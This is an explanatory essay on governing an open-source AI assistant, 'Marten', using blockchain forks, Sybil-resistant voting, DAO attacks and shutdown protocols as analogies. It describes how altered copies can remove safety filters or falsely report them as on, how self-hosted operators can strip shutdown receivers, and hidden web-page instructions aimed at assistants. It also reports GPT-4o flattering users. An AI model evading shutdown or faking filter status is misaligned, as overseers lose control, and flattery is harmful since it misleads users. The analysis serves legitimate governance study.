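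A new chain can reduce these disadvantages by giving coins to everyone who holds coins on the old one. The developers of eCash, a planned fork of Bitcoin, intend to do this (Faridi, 2026, *Bitcoin Holders Prepare For Matching ECash (ECX) Balances*). Free coins give people a reason to look at a new chain, but recipients can sell them the same day.

Mining also slows a breakaway chain that few miners join. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of finding a block only once every 2,016 blocks, and Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow* notes that a breakaway chain inherits the difficulty set for the whole network. At two blocks a day, BIP-110's chain would have needed about 2.8 years to complete a 2,016-block period. Bitcoin Cash had avoided this problem by adding a rule that quickly lowered the difficulty when blocks came slowly.

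### How far an AI system resembles a ledger

A copied model works without anybody's agreement. Its weights produce the same output however many people run them, even on a computer with no internet connection. If Marten's user deletes the filter, the program he writes with the assistant will run on any machine, whether or not anyone recognises his copy as the real Marten. Blockchain governance therefore gives little reason to think that a project can bind private copies of a model.

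It is more relevant to the services around a model. Suppose Marten opens a marketplace where 2,000 developers sell plug-ins, with accounts, ratings and a shared list of web pages known to contain hidden instructions. A fork would start with no sellers, no ratings and an out-of-date list. Hive's founders could download the entire ledger because it was public, but a fork's founders couldn't copy Marten's accounts and payment records, which sit on its own servers. WP Engine's customers were in a similar position when WordPress.org cut them off from updates, because they had the code but not the service.

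Marten's members could use this dependence to help enforce their vote, for instance by closing the accounts of sellers whose plug-ins disable the filter. That would affect companies that build on Marten and want its customers. Excluding a user who runs an altered copy would be harder, because the user can make the copy report that the filter is on. Marten's members could rely only on what they can observe on its own servers. Someone who wants malicious software may not need the marketplace at all.

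Someone who breaks with a model's developer can usually still publish where people look for models. Hugging Face hosts both official releases and copies with the safeguards removed, so Eric Hartford could reach much the same audience with his altered versions of LLaMA as Meta had with the originals. Bitcoin Cash, by contrast, had to persuade exchanges to list it and shops to accept it.

Tying an assistant to a shared service would also give the project's leaders more power over contributors. Leaders listen to contributors who can take the code elsewhere, but they would have less reason to listen if those who left lost every customer. The project could then enforce its safety rules better, but its leaders could also adopt bad rules more easily.

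### Does a split vindicate the decision or defeat it?

Supporters of blockchain governance see a split as a peaceful end to an argument that might otherwise never be settled. Ethereum's majority got the refund it wanted, the minority kept a ledger on which the code's result was final, and holders had coins on both chains. Steem's users escaped a buyer they could not outvote, which small shareholders in an ordinary company could hardly have done. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a great deal of bitcoin, took a similar view of the split in August 2026. The Defiant quotes him as saying that Bitcoin had "worked exactly as designed", since the proposal's supporters could leave and nobody else had to follow.

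The process was not entirely peaceful. Steem's new witnesses confiscated tokens from people who had left, and thousands of Bitcoin nodes ended up on a dead chain. Some miners worked on it for about 18 hours without knowing, and the mining company Ocean promised them roughly 0.3 bitcoin in compensation. Still, most of those who refused kept their property and could follow the rules they preferred, which is more than most political systems offer their minorities.

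The objection is that a decision has failed if the people it targets can escape it. Ethereum reversed the theft from The DAO on only one of the two chains. On the other, Ethereum Classic, the attacker still had 3.6 million coins, worth about $6 million at the price on 18 August 2016. That was much less than the $50 million he had taken, but he kept a large reward even though over 85% of the votes had been cast for reversing the theft.

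BIP-110 shows the same weakness in a case where the people who left wanted a stricter rule, partly because they feared that others would store illegal material on the ledger. Leaving kept the data they objected to off their own nodes, but everyone else went on adding it to Bitcoin. A split can exempt people from a rule they dislike, but it is almost useless for restraining others, which is the purpose of most safety rules.

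As with forks of ordinary software, the answer depends on who bears the consequences. The dispute over block sizes was mostly about the users' own money, so each group could accept the results of its own choice. A rule against theft or malicious software, however, protects other people. The attacker's coins on Ethereum Classic were at least worth only 16% as much as they would have been on the main chain, but a copy of Marten without its filter writes malicious software just as well as before.

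## Weighted voting that resists fake identities

Marten's filter passed by 90 votes to 10 among maintainers who know one another's work. Suppose the project now lets its 10,000 users vote too, with one vote per account. Opening an account takes a minute, so a user who dislikes the filter could open 500 and cast 500 votes. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by creating many false identities. Debian prevents it by vetting its members, but it has only about a thousand. Projects that want a larger electorate have looked for vote-counting methods that make false identities useless or at least expensive.

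### Why false identities are hard to exclude

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. He showed that without a trusted authority to certify who is who, nobody can in practice rule out false identities. His argument also applies to strangers who vote online.

A member of such a network can test newcomers herself, for instance by giving each one a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation. But if an attacker's computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest one she admits, the attacker can solve 50 puzzles and pass as 50 members. She also has to test everyone at the same moment, because if she spreads the tests over a week, an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of members.

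Members could instead vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, three conspirators can admit as many false members as they like. Even a lone attacker with an ordinary computer can gain extra identities if members don't coordinate their tests. In a network of 300 honest members, the attacker can pass three members' tests under one name, the next three members' tests under another, and so on, ending up with 100 identities that everyone accepts.

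Excluding an attacker who uses fake identities would require participants to have computers of nearly equal power, tests to run simultaneously across the whole network, and more participants to vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. He also warned about authorities that people rely on without noticing. For example, a project that gives one vote to each GitHub account depends on GitHub to limit how many accounts a person opens. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the problem, but adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate.

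### Five ways to weight a vote

A project that cannot exclude fake identities can still choose what determines a vote's weight. The main options differ in their assumptions about voters and in the money or effort that cheating takes.

| Votes depend on | Assumption | Cost of a false vote | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Few people open more than one | A minute's work | Anyone who automates sign-ups |
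| Tokens | People with money at stake want the project to do well | The price of a token, which the buyer can resell | Rich holders and exchanges |
| Contributions | Those who do the work judge best | A patch good enough for maintainers to accept | Paid developers and their employers |
| Reputation | Members recognise good judgement in one another | Months of good behaviour, or the price of an old account | Long-standing members and their friends |
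| Verified people | A checker gives each person one credential | The price of a forged, bought or borrowed credential | Everyone able and willing to enrol |

Weighting votes by contribution would give companies a great deal of power. In OpenSearch's first year, for example, a vote weighted by lines of code would have let Amazon decide everything. Weighting by contribution also rewards people who split one change into ten small ones, and AI tools have made small changes easy to produce. Weighting by reputation has the same weakness as vouching if members award reputation to one another, because a group of fake members can praise each other.

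### Bought and borrowed votes

Token-weighted voting has been tried the longest, mostly in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage shared money and software through smart contracts and votes. *SoK* explains that DAOs weight votes by token because one person can hold many blockchain addresses. Someone who divides 100 tokens among 25 addresses still has 100 votes, so attackers gain nothing from false identities and instead acquire more tokens.

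Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a currency meant to keep a steady value, lost $182 million this way on 17 April 2022. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority immediately enact a proposal submitted at least 24 hours earlier. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised the proposal as a donation to Ukraine and waited out the day. The attacker then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. The attacker used that one transaction to acquire the votes, pass the proposal, empty the treasury and repay the loan, so nobody had time to vote against it. The profit was around $76 million.

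The loan worked because Beanstalk let people vote with tokens as soon as they acquired them. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes considering how long voters have held their tokens, which would make a loan of a few seconds useless. Beanstalk responded by requiring several people to approve changes by hand, giving up some of the automation that had attracted its users.

A delay doesn't stop somebody who buys tokens and keeps them. In July 2024 a pseudonymous investor, Humpy, and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound, a lending service run by a DAO, to put part of its treasury into an investment product the group had designed. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) shows that a proposal submitted on 15 July lost, with about 119,000 votes for and 579,000 against. Within two weeks the group tried again and won by 682,191 to 633,636. The Block's *$24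 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the decision would have transferred 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million.

Between the two votes, the opposition had grown by about 55,000 votes and the support by about 564,000. At the price of the day, those extra supporting votes represented some $27 million in tokens, more than the sum at stake. But anyone who had bought tokens to vote still owned them afterwards, so the true cost was trading fees and the risk of a fall in price. (The price did fall by almost 7% in the day after the vote.)

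Opinions differ on whether this was an attack. Compound's security adviser thought it could count as one, because the group kept trying to take funds against the clear wishes of the other delegates. Humpy said that talk of stealing was misleading and that the arrangement let nobody divert the money. Critics replied that only the Golden Boys could withdraw it. Nobody had broken a voting rule, so the two sides had to negotiate. According to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024), Humpy's side dropped the transfer, and Compound's growth team offered a concession, a new product that would pay token holders 30% of the reserves added each year.

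Only 57 addresses took part in the second vote, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Low participation is common. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) studied 50 DAOs and found that in the median one, recent votes drew about 4.3% of all tokens. A buyer with slightly more than that could outvote everyone who normally takes part, if nobody else turned up to resist. Some insiders already have enough votes without buying more. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which founders, developers and other contributors could, on average, decide matters alone in 7.54% of them.

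### Quadratic voting and its weakness

Quadratic voting was meant to reduce the power of large holders. Casting v votes on one question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100. People who care strongly about a question can cast extra votes, but someone with 100 times as many credits as a neighbour can cast only ten times as many votes on it.

This works only if each voter has one identity. A person with a budget of B credits can cast √B votes through one account. If she divides the budget equally among k accounts, each has B/k credits and casts √(B/k) votes, so together they cast

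k × √(B/k) = √(kB).

Under quadratic voting, a voter with 100 credits gets 10 votes if she uses one account, 50 if she splits the credits evenly across 25 accounts, and 100 if she splits them across 100 accounts. In the last case each credit counts as one vote, so large holdings are no longer discounted.

A project might hope to prevent this by charging a fee for each account that votes. Suppose the fee is c credits. An account that holds x credits for voting then costs x + c in total and casts √x votes, or √x/(x + c) votes per credit spent. That figure is highest when x = c, where it equals 1/(2√c), so the best an attacker can do with a large budget is about

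B/(2√c) votes.

If the fee c is 1, an attacker with a budget of 100 can buy 50 votes through 50 accounts. Doubling the fee reduces this only to about 35 votes. At any fee, an attacker with twice the budget gets twice the votes, as under token-weighted voting.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved that the same thing happens under every rule that gives large holdings diminishing voting power. They also recalculated 50 recent votes from five DAOs under several such rules. An attacker would need $302.6 million in tokens to match all the votes in an average decision at Uniswap, a currency exchange run by a DAO, if each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, $74,900 divided among many accounts would be enough, while the same amount in a single account would supply only 0.38% of the votes needed.

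These calculations assume that honest holders keep all their tokens in one account and that an attack doesn't bring out more voters. If all the large holders also split their tokens across accounts, the result would move back towards one vote per token. Quadratic voting on an open network therefore mainly penalises holders who don't split their tokens, either because they are honest or because they don't know they can.

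Marten would probably give credits away instead of selling them, which would give false accounts an even larger advantage. If each account receives 100 credits, an honest user can cast 10 votes, while someone with 25 accounts has 2,500 credits and can cast 250 votes.

### Can a rule make extra votes pointless?

Economists and computer scientists call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from casting more than one vote. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, and the known rules that are respond so little to voters that few projects would want them.

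Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider the simplest form of cheating, in which a person repeats the same vote. If repeating a vote never helps the person who does it, and voting never hurts the person who votes, then an identical extra vote cannot change the result. The result can depend only on which opinions have at least one supporter, so 99 votes to 1 must produce the same winner as 1 to 99. But a rule that treats the two options equally would have to reverse the winner when the numbers are reversed, so no such rule can meet both conditions.

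Letting chance decide some votes helps very little. For a choice between two options, the most responsive rule that resists fake identities picks an option with unanimous support and otherwise flips a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that this rule would flip the coin even if the vote were 100 to 1.

Rules that favour one option don't need the coin. For example, Marten could keep the filter on if even one member wants it. An attacker with 500 accounts would then have no more power than an attacker with one. But any member could also keep a badly designed filter on forever.

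Wagman and Conitzer found a more useful escape for cases where each extra vote has a cost. They set the value of winning at 1 for every voter and the cost of an extra vote at c. If one more vote never raises the chance of winning by more than c, it is never worth buying. When one option has a votes and the other has b, with a at least as large as b and both above zero, the best rule of this kind picks the leading option with probability

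½ + c(a − b), up to a maximum of 1.

If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes winning certain. In general, a lead of at least 1/(2c) votes guarantees a win. Large elections seldom end that close, so the majority nearly always wins.

But c is the cost of a vote relative to the value of winning. If a false account costs $1 and a company would gain $1 million from removing Marten's filter, c is one millionth, and the leading side is certain to win only if it leads by 500,000 votes, far more than Marten's 10,000 users could cast. Wagman and Conitzer's example of such a cost was the effort of opening an email account and solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to keep out automated programs. AI agents can solve these puzzles, keep hundreds of accounts active and write a different comment from each one. This lowers c further, because the attacker no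 longer has to pay people to do it.

Attackers can also share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer designed a second rule that resists groups of attackers who split it, but this rule often overrides the majority. When c is 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of voters support an option, the rule picks the less popular side at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

### A higher threshold for change

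In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) accept that some votes will be false and that false votes may benefit whoever casts them. Their more modest goal is that false votes should never push through a change that most real voters oppose, and that real voters should still be able to make changes.

Let s be the share of votes that are false. The worst case for a proposed change is that all the false votes support it. It has a real majority only if more than half of the remaining 1 − s also support it, so the total in favour must exceed

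s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

If 20% of votes are false, a change needs more than 60% of all votes to pass. Suppose Marten's users vote on removing the filter, and 580 of 1,000 votes are in favour. If 200 votes are false, all of them in favour, only 380 of the 800 real voters want the filter gone. The change would pass under a simple majority rule, but 58% is below the 60% threshold, so the filter stays.

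False voters may instead oppose a change. The most that real voters can then muster is 1 − s, which has to exceed the same threshold:

1 − s > (1 + s)/2, which is true only if s < 1/3.

If the false voters' share is below one third, real voters can still get their way when enough of them agree. Once it reaches one third, the false voters can block everything.

| False share of votes | Support a change needs | Real voters who must agree if all false votes oppose it |
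|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| 10% | Over 55% | Over 61% |
| 20% | Over 60% | Over 75% |
| 30% | Over 65% | Over 93% |
| 33.3% | Over 66.7% | More than all of them |

The impossibility results don't apply to this rule because it favours the status quo and assumes a limit on the number of false votes. The rule therefore protects a safety filter that Marten already has, but lets a third of the votes block a new one. Marten could avoid this by making the filter the default in its rules, so that only a large majority could remove it, since the arithmetic works whichever option the project chooses to favour.

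Marten would also have to estimate s. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest investigating a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. If Marten checked 100 voters and judged 20 to be false, the true share could easily be as high as 28%, and a cautious project would set the threshold at 64% instead of 60%. Sampling works only if investigators can recognise false accounts. If they missed well-made ones, the project would set the threshold too low.

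Low turnout makes matters worse. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, extend the model to real voters who abstain. Let f be the false share of everyone entitled to vote, and m the share who are real but abstain. If the abstainers may hold any opinion, a rule can protect the real majority and still allow change only when

3f + 2m < 1.

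So even with no false voters, more than half the electorate must take part. If only 41% vote, as in Debian's ballot on language models, even a unanimous result can't prove that most members agree.

If the people who abstain have the same mix of opinions as those who vote, the condition relaxes to 3f + m < 1, which means false votes must make up less than a third of all votes cast. An attacker needs far fewer false accounts to reach a third when turnout is low. The attacker would need 5,000 if all of Marten's 10,000 users voted, but only 250 if 500 did.

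### Proof of personhood

Every threshold depends on how many voters are fake, so a project might prefer to check that each voter is real. Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Of the three systems Bennett and colleagues discuss, Worldcoin relies on biometrics, BrightID on who knows whom, and Gitcoin Passport on "stamps", pieces of evidence that a user collects from other services.

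None of these systems avoids Douceur's argument. Worldcoin requires voters to trust a central authority, BrightID depends on a form of vouching, and Passport relies on all the companies whose accounts count as evidence. But even an imperfect check can make a false vote more expensive.

Bennett and colleagues identify three aims that existing systems cannot all meet at once: protecting privacy, including everyone, and resisting people who collect credentials to cheat. A body scan is hard to fake, but people cannot change their eyes or face if the record leaks. If anybody can connect the credential to the ballot, an employee may hesitate to vote against a feature that her employer wants. Some people will refuse to enrol and others will be unable to, so a strict check excludes real voters along with fake ones. Loosening the check includes more people but makes cheating easier.

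Gitcoin has had to deal with fake identities because it distributes money to open-source projects. Its quadratic formula favors a project with many small donors over one with a single large donor. In the formula's basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donation of $100 yields $100. If the same donor gives $4 under each of 25 names, the project receives (25 × 2)², or $2,500, of which $2,400 comes from the fund. *New Online Communities* (2023) describes how people can exploit such formulas with coordinated false identities, and proposes using machine learning to detect those identities from patterns in voting records.

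Checks like Gitcoin's stamps make each fake identity more expensive, but people can create or buy these credentials in bulk. Bennett and colleagues conclude that proof of personhood protects a vote only when the credentials cost more than the attacker stands to win. If a credential cost $20, the 250 needed to block a change in Marten's low-turnout vote would cost $5,000, a small expense for a company that stands to gain $1 million.

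A person with a genuine credential can still sell her vote, or let an AI agent use the credential to read the proposals and vote for her. Proof of personhood limits an attacker to one vote for each person willing to lend an identity, which is an improvement on unlimited accounts, but it doesn't ensure that voters have read what they are voting on.

Bennett and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods. A proposal might have to pass both a quadratic vote and a token-weighted one, so that an attacker who wins the quadratic vote with false accounts still has to buy a majority of the tokens. Or it might need a minimum number of verified supporters as well as enough votes overall. For Marten, contributors could take the place of token holders. Each extra requirement also gives somebody another way to block a change, so combining methods suits votes to weaken a safeguard better than urgent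 votes to add one.

### What a vote on an AI model controls

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the proposals with broad support. Fake identities were not much of a threat, because the organisers recruited the participants and an outsider could not simply join with 500 accounts. But the participants controlled very little, because Anthropic chose how to turn the votes into training and what to do with the model afterwards.

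Marten's maintainers could give voters more power than that by promising to publish only releases that follow the result of the vote. Voters would then control the official version, including its default settings and the hosted service.

This also determines who would cheat. A user who wants malicious software can change his own copy, so he has no reason to open 500 accounts. False votes are useful to people who want to change what others run. For example, someone who hides instructions in web pages would want other people's assistants to lose the filter, and a secure vote helps prevent that.

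Even a unanimous vote by 10,000 verified users would not bind copies of the project. Anyone who starts a fork can also choose who votes in it, as Hive's founders did when they left out Justin Sun's tokens.

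## Shutdown protocols and the copies they reach

Debian took five weeks to settle its rule on language models. If Marten's maintainers learned that criminals were taking over users' computers through a flaw in the assistant, they would need to act within hours. A shutdown protocol specifies, before such an emergency, who may stop a system, when, and by what technical means.

### The parts of a stop

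The trigger is the event that justifies a stop, such as a confirmed attack. The authority is the person or group who decides that the event has happened and orders the stop. The signal carries that order to the running systems, perhaps as a signed message or a new release. The receiver is the part of each system that acts on the signal by closing the program or turning off a risky feature.

Suppose any three of Marten's five security officers can order a stop. Each copy of the assistant checks Marten's server once an hour and shuts down if it finds an order with three valid signatures. Marten controls this check on its hosted service because it owns the computers. On a self-hosted copy, the check is a few lines of open-source code on the operator's machine, and the licence lets him run the assistant without it. The signatures prove who sent the order, but a self-hosted copy shuts down only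 if its operator has left the check in place.

An operator can object to the receiver without meaning harm. A hospital or bank may not want strangers to be able to halt its software during the working day. The maintainers of a fork will probably want emergency orders to come from their own officers, not Marten's.

### What each signal reaches

| Signal | Hosted service | Self-hosted official version | Fork or altered copy |
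|---|---|---|---|
| End the hosted service | Stops for everyone | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Withdraw the download | Keeps running | Keeps running, but newcomers need another source | Keeps running |
| Revoke a key | Locks out one customer | Loses any online service that needs the key | Loses the same services, if it uses them |
| Push an update | Changes at once | Changes when the operator or an automatic updater installs it | Changes if its maintainers adopt the update |
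| Send a built-in stop order | Stops | Stops if the receiver is in place and online | Stops if its maintainers kept Marten's receiver |

Withdrawing a download slows the spread of a system without stopping any copy that already runs. It works best in the first hours after a release, before many people have the files and can share them again. (Hosting sites can also take down copies that other people upload.)

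A key is a code that lets a program use an online service. Many self-hosted assistants send each request to a large model on a company's servers. If the company revokes the operator's key, the assistant still starts but can't reach the model. The company can therefore stop an assistant from working even though it didn't write the software and doesn't run it. It can't do this when the model runs on the operator's own machine, because the assistant doesn't need a key to use it.

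Updates and built-in orders are the only signals in the table that can change a self-hosted program itself. Both need a working receiver. For an update, the receiver is the part of the program that fetches and installs new versions.

### A model OpenAI could withdraw and one it could not

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from ChatGPT users.

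The signal and the receiver worked well, but the trigger came late. Before launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and a small group of users had liked it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery.

Three months later OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to be downloaded more than three million times a month. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the model fits on a single H100, a graphics processor for data centres, so an operator doesn't need a large cluster to run it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model and that the company could not then add protections or "revoke access".

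The company therefore did more of its checking beforehand. Its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking, and judged that it still did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

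Testing before release can only partly replace the ability to shut a model down, because it finds only the problems that somebody thinks to look for. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious after the public started using it. If gpt-oss-120b turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could warn people and offer a replacement, but each operator would decide whether to switch.

California lawmakers ran into the same limit with SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to describe when they would do so. Open-source developers objected that an early draft seemed to cover copies on other people's computers. The final text covered only training and the copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could have met the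 shutdown requirement by stopping its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running.

The narrower wording left out the copies that are hardest to stop. But no developer of open weights could have met a duty to stop every copy, so such a duty would have amounted to a ban on releasing weights openly. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off the machines a customer was using. That could have stopped some copies outside the developer's control, but not those on computers that people own.

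### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

A shutdown on a blockchain can affect every user at once because they all depend on the same ledger. MakerDAO is a DAO on Ethereum that issues Dai, a currency meant to stay worth about one dollar. Borrowers create Dai by locking up other assets as collateral. For years, holders of MakerDAO's voting token, MKR, could shut the whole system down.

MakerDAO's *ESM* describes how MKR holders deposited their tokens in a contract called the Emergency Shutdown Module. Once the deposits reached a set total, anyone could trigger the shutdown. Borrowers could then immediately withdraw any collateral beyond what they owed. *Emergency Shutdown*, a copy of MakerDAO's guide, explains that Dai holders could exchange their Dai for a fixed amount of the remaining collateral after collateral sales already under way had finished.

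The shutdown was meant for two emergencies, a critical bug and a takeover of the voting by malicious token holders. MakerDAO's *How New Blockchain Apps Make It Easier To Use DeFi* says that, because of the second risk, the total deposit required to trigger it was not meant to be a majority. Depositors permanently lost their tokens whether or not the shutdown went ahead, a rule intended to discourage frivolous use. After a bug, the remaining holders could vote to compensate them. After a takeover, depositors could recover their tokens only by starting a fork that restored them and removed the attackers' tokens, much as Hive's founders left out Justin Sun's.

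Setting the total was difficult, because someone could trigger the stop for profit. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis from 2022, considers an attacker who borrows MKR, sells it, triggers the stop, and buys the tokens back after the price collapses. Let T be the number of tokens needed for the stop, B the number the attacker can borrow, P the price before the stop and L the price after it. The attack loses money if

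T × P > B × (P − L), or T > B × (1 − L/P).

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* assumed that an attacker could borrow 110,000 MKR and that the price would fall from $1,500 to $75. Under those assumptions, the attack would lose money only if the shutdown threshold exceeded 104,500 MKR. At the threshold of the time, 150,000 MKR, the attacker would have lost $68.25 million. The threshold had been 100,000 MKR before the increase that MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed that May, and at that level the same attack would have made $6.75 million.

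A higher threshold made the shutdown safer from attackers but harder to use in an emergency. The analysis also noted that a holder who learned of a critical bug would be better off selling their tokens than destroying them, and suggested that the community consider disabling the shutdown. The threshold had been 50,000 MKR in another copy of *Emergency Shutdown*. By March 2025 it was 500,000 MKR, and MakerDAO's *Emergency Shutdown Module* showed total deposits of 0.001306 MKR.

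MakerDAO, by then renamed Sky, disabled the stop on 19 May 2025 (Sky, *Upgrade Timeline*) while replacing MKR with a new voting token. The proposal (Sky, 2025) set the number of tokens required to trigger the stop to infinity. It also let voters cancel a decision during the 48 hours before it takes effect. This may stop a bad decision in time, but it gives the power to the voters as a whole, whereas the old stop also protected a minority from them.

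ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Chief Migration Smart Contracts* (2025) confirmed that burning MakerDAO's MKR tokens could no longer trigger a shutdown, but did not assess the economic effects of losing this shutdown mechanism. ChainSecurity also audited USDD, a separate currency that reuses some of MakerDAO's code, and describes a shutdown module within USDD's own system. MakerDAO's voters could therefore neither shut down USDD nor remove its shutdown module.

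### Bitcoin's shared alert key

Bitcoin once had an alert system that reached other people's nodes directly. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, added it in haste after a serious fault in August 2010, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*. Anyone with a particular secret key could send a message to every node, and in early versions could also make the software stop sending payments. The first alert went out in February 2012.

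Developers later removed the alert system from Bitcoin's main software. *Completing the retirement of the alert system* (Andrew C, 2016) quotes the reasons given by another developer, Gregory Maxwell. Everyone who could send alerts shared one key, so nobody could tell which of them had sent a message. One holder had given the key to the exchange Mt. Gox, where intruders later broke into the systems and Japanese police seized the chief executive's equipment. Some people also wrongly believed that the key gave its holders the right to govern Bitcoin. For example, an employee of one company wanted developers to use it to change the mining difficulty remotely.

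Maxwell found that a few other currencies used copies of Bitcoin's code in which the receiver still accepted Bitcoin's key, which meant that whoever held the key could also send alerts to those currencies' users. He could not remove the receiver from their software, so he asked their developers to do it.

Bishop (2018) published Bitcoin's alert key in *Alert key disclosure* on 2 July, when fewer than 4% of Bitcoin's nodes still ran software that someone could attack with it. Anyone could then sign an alert, so a signature no longer gave a message any authority. Careful developers who fork a project therefore have a good reason to remove an inherited shutdown mechanism or replace its key, since leaving it alone gives strangers power over the fork's users.

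### WordPress's update channel

WordPress, the software behind more than 40% of websites, has no stop order, but its update channel has reached millions of sites that other people run. In September 2024, WP Engine lost its access to WordPress.org because of a dispute with WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg over money and trademarks. In October, Mullenweg's side used the update channel to replace one of WP Engine's products on other people's sites.

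The product was Advanced Custom Fields, a plugin (an add-on program) with more than two million active installations. WordPress.org announced in *Secure Custom Fields* (2024) that its security team had forked the plugin to fix a security problem and remove sales prompts. Sites that took automatic plugin updates from WordPress.org would switch to the fork without their owners doing anything. Other sites that used WordPress.org's service could switch by accepting an update.

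The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) cites WP Engine's chief technology officer on why this channel is so powerful. He said that the standard WordPress software has the address of WordPress.org's update site written into it, and that users have no setting to change it. He also called the security problem minor. The order records that Mullenweg personally owns the WordPress.org domain name and runs a company that competes with WP Engine. Until shortly before the case, WP Engine's chief executive thought the site belonged to a non-profit foundation.

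WP Tavern's *ACF Plugin Forked to ‘Secure Custom Fields’ Plugin* reports that the switch did not affect the sites that WP Engine hosted. After losing access to WordPress.org, the company had set up its own update service for its customers on 1 October. When Mullenweg cut those sites off from WordPress.org, he also lost the ability to change their software.

On 10 December the court ordered him and his company to stop interfering with WP Engine's plugins and to restore its access. They had 72 hours to return the plugin, according to WP Tavern's *Court Grants WP Engine Preliminary Injunction Against Automattic*. The order was preliminary, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in April 2026, as Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al* shows. Some WordPress community leaders responded by building FAIR, a separate system for distributing updates. In *Open Source*, Harbuz hopes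 FAIR will lead to collective control.

Marten could use such a channel to send a safety fix to people who have never heard of its votes. The WordPress site owners had left automatic updates on because they wanted security fixes, not because they had taken Mullenweg's side. A project that uses its update channel in a commercial fight gives operators a reason to turn off updates, and those who do will miss its safety fixes.

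### How fixes spread among OpenClaw's users

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on its users' own devices and acts for them through email, calendars and other services. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025, and the project now has a foundation. In the last week of January 2026, the number of copies reachable over the public internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. OpenClaw's documentation advised against exposing it this way.

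On 29 January the project released a fix for a flaw that let attackers take over a user's assistant. The public learned of the flaw on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The security company SecurityScorecard then searched the internet and found 40,214 exposed copies at 28,663 addresses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 of the exposed copies could be taken over remotely. HEAL Security's account of the same research adds that 78% of exposed copies still ran versions from before the fix, under the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

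These scans miss copies kept off the public internet. Careful operators are more likely to keep their copies private and to install updates, so the 78% probably overstates the share of all OpenClaw users who were running outdated versions. Censys also noted that most of the copies it could reach still required a token, a kind of password.

By late March the proportion at risk appeared much lower. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks that found more than 500,000 exposed copies, of which over 15,000, or about 3%, were open to known takeover attacks. In February, SecurityScorecard's 12,812 had been 32% of the copies it found, or 45% of the addresses. The surveys may have counted differently, but the lower proportion suggests that most operators got fixes or started with a newer version. The number of vulnerable copies did not fall, because the total had grown about twelvefold.

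Operators also had to keep updating their software. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 April, an average of about six a day.

Fewer operators would probably follow a stop order than installed these fixes. The flaws endangered the operators' own files and passwords, so installing an update was in their interest. A stop order would take away an assistant they rely on, perhaps to protect strangers. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the project's maintainers describe users complaining about restrictions much milder than a shutdown.

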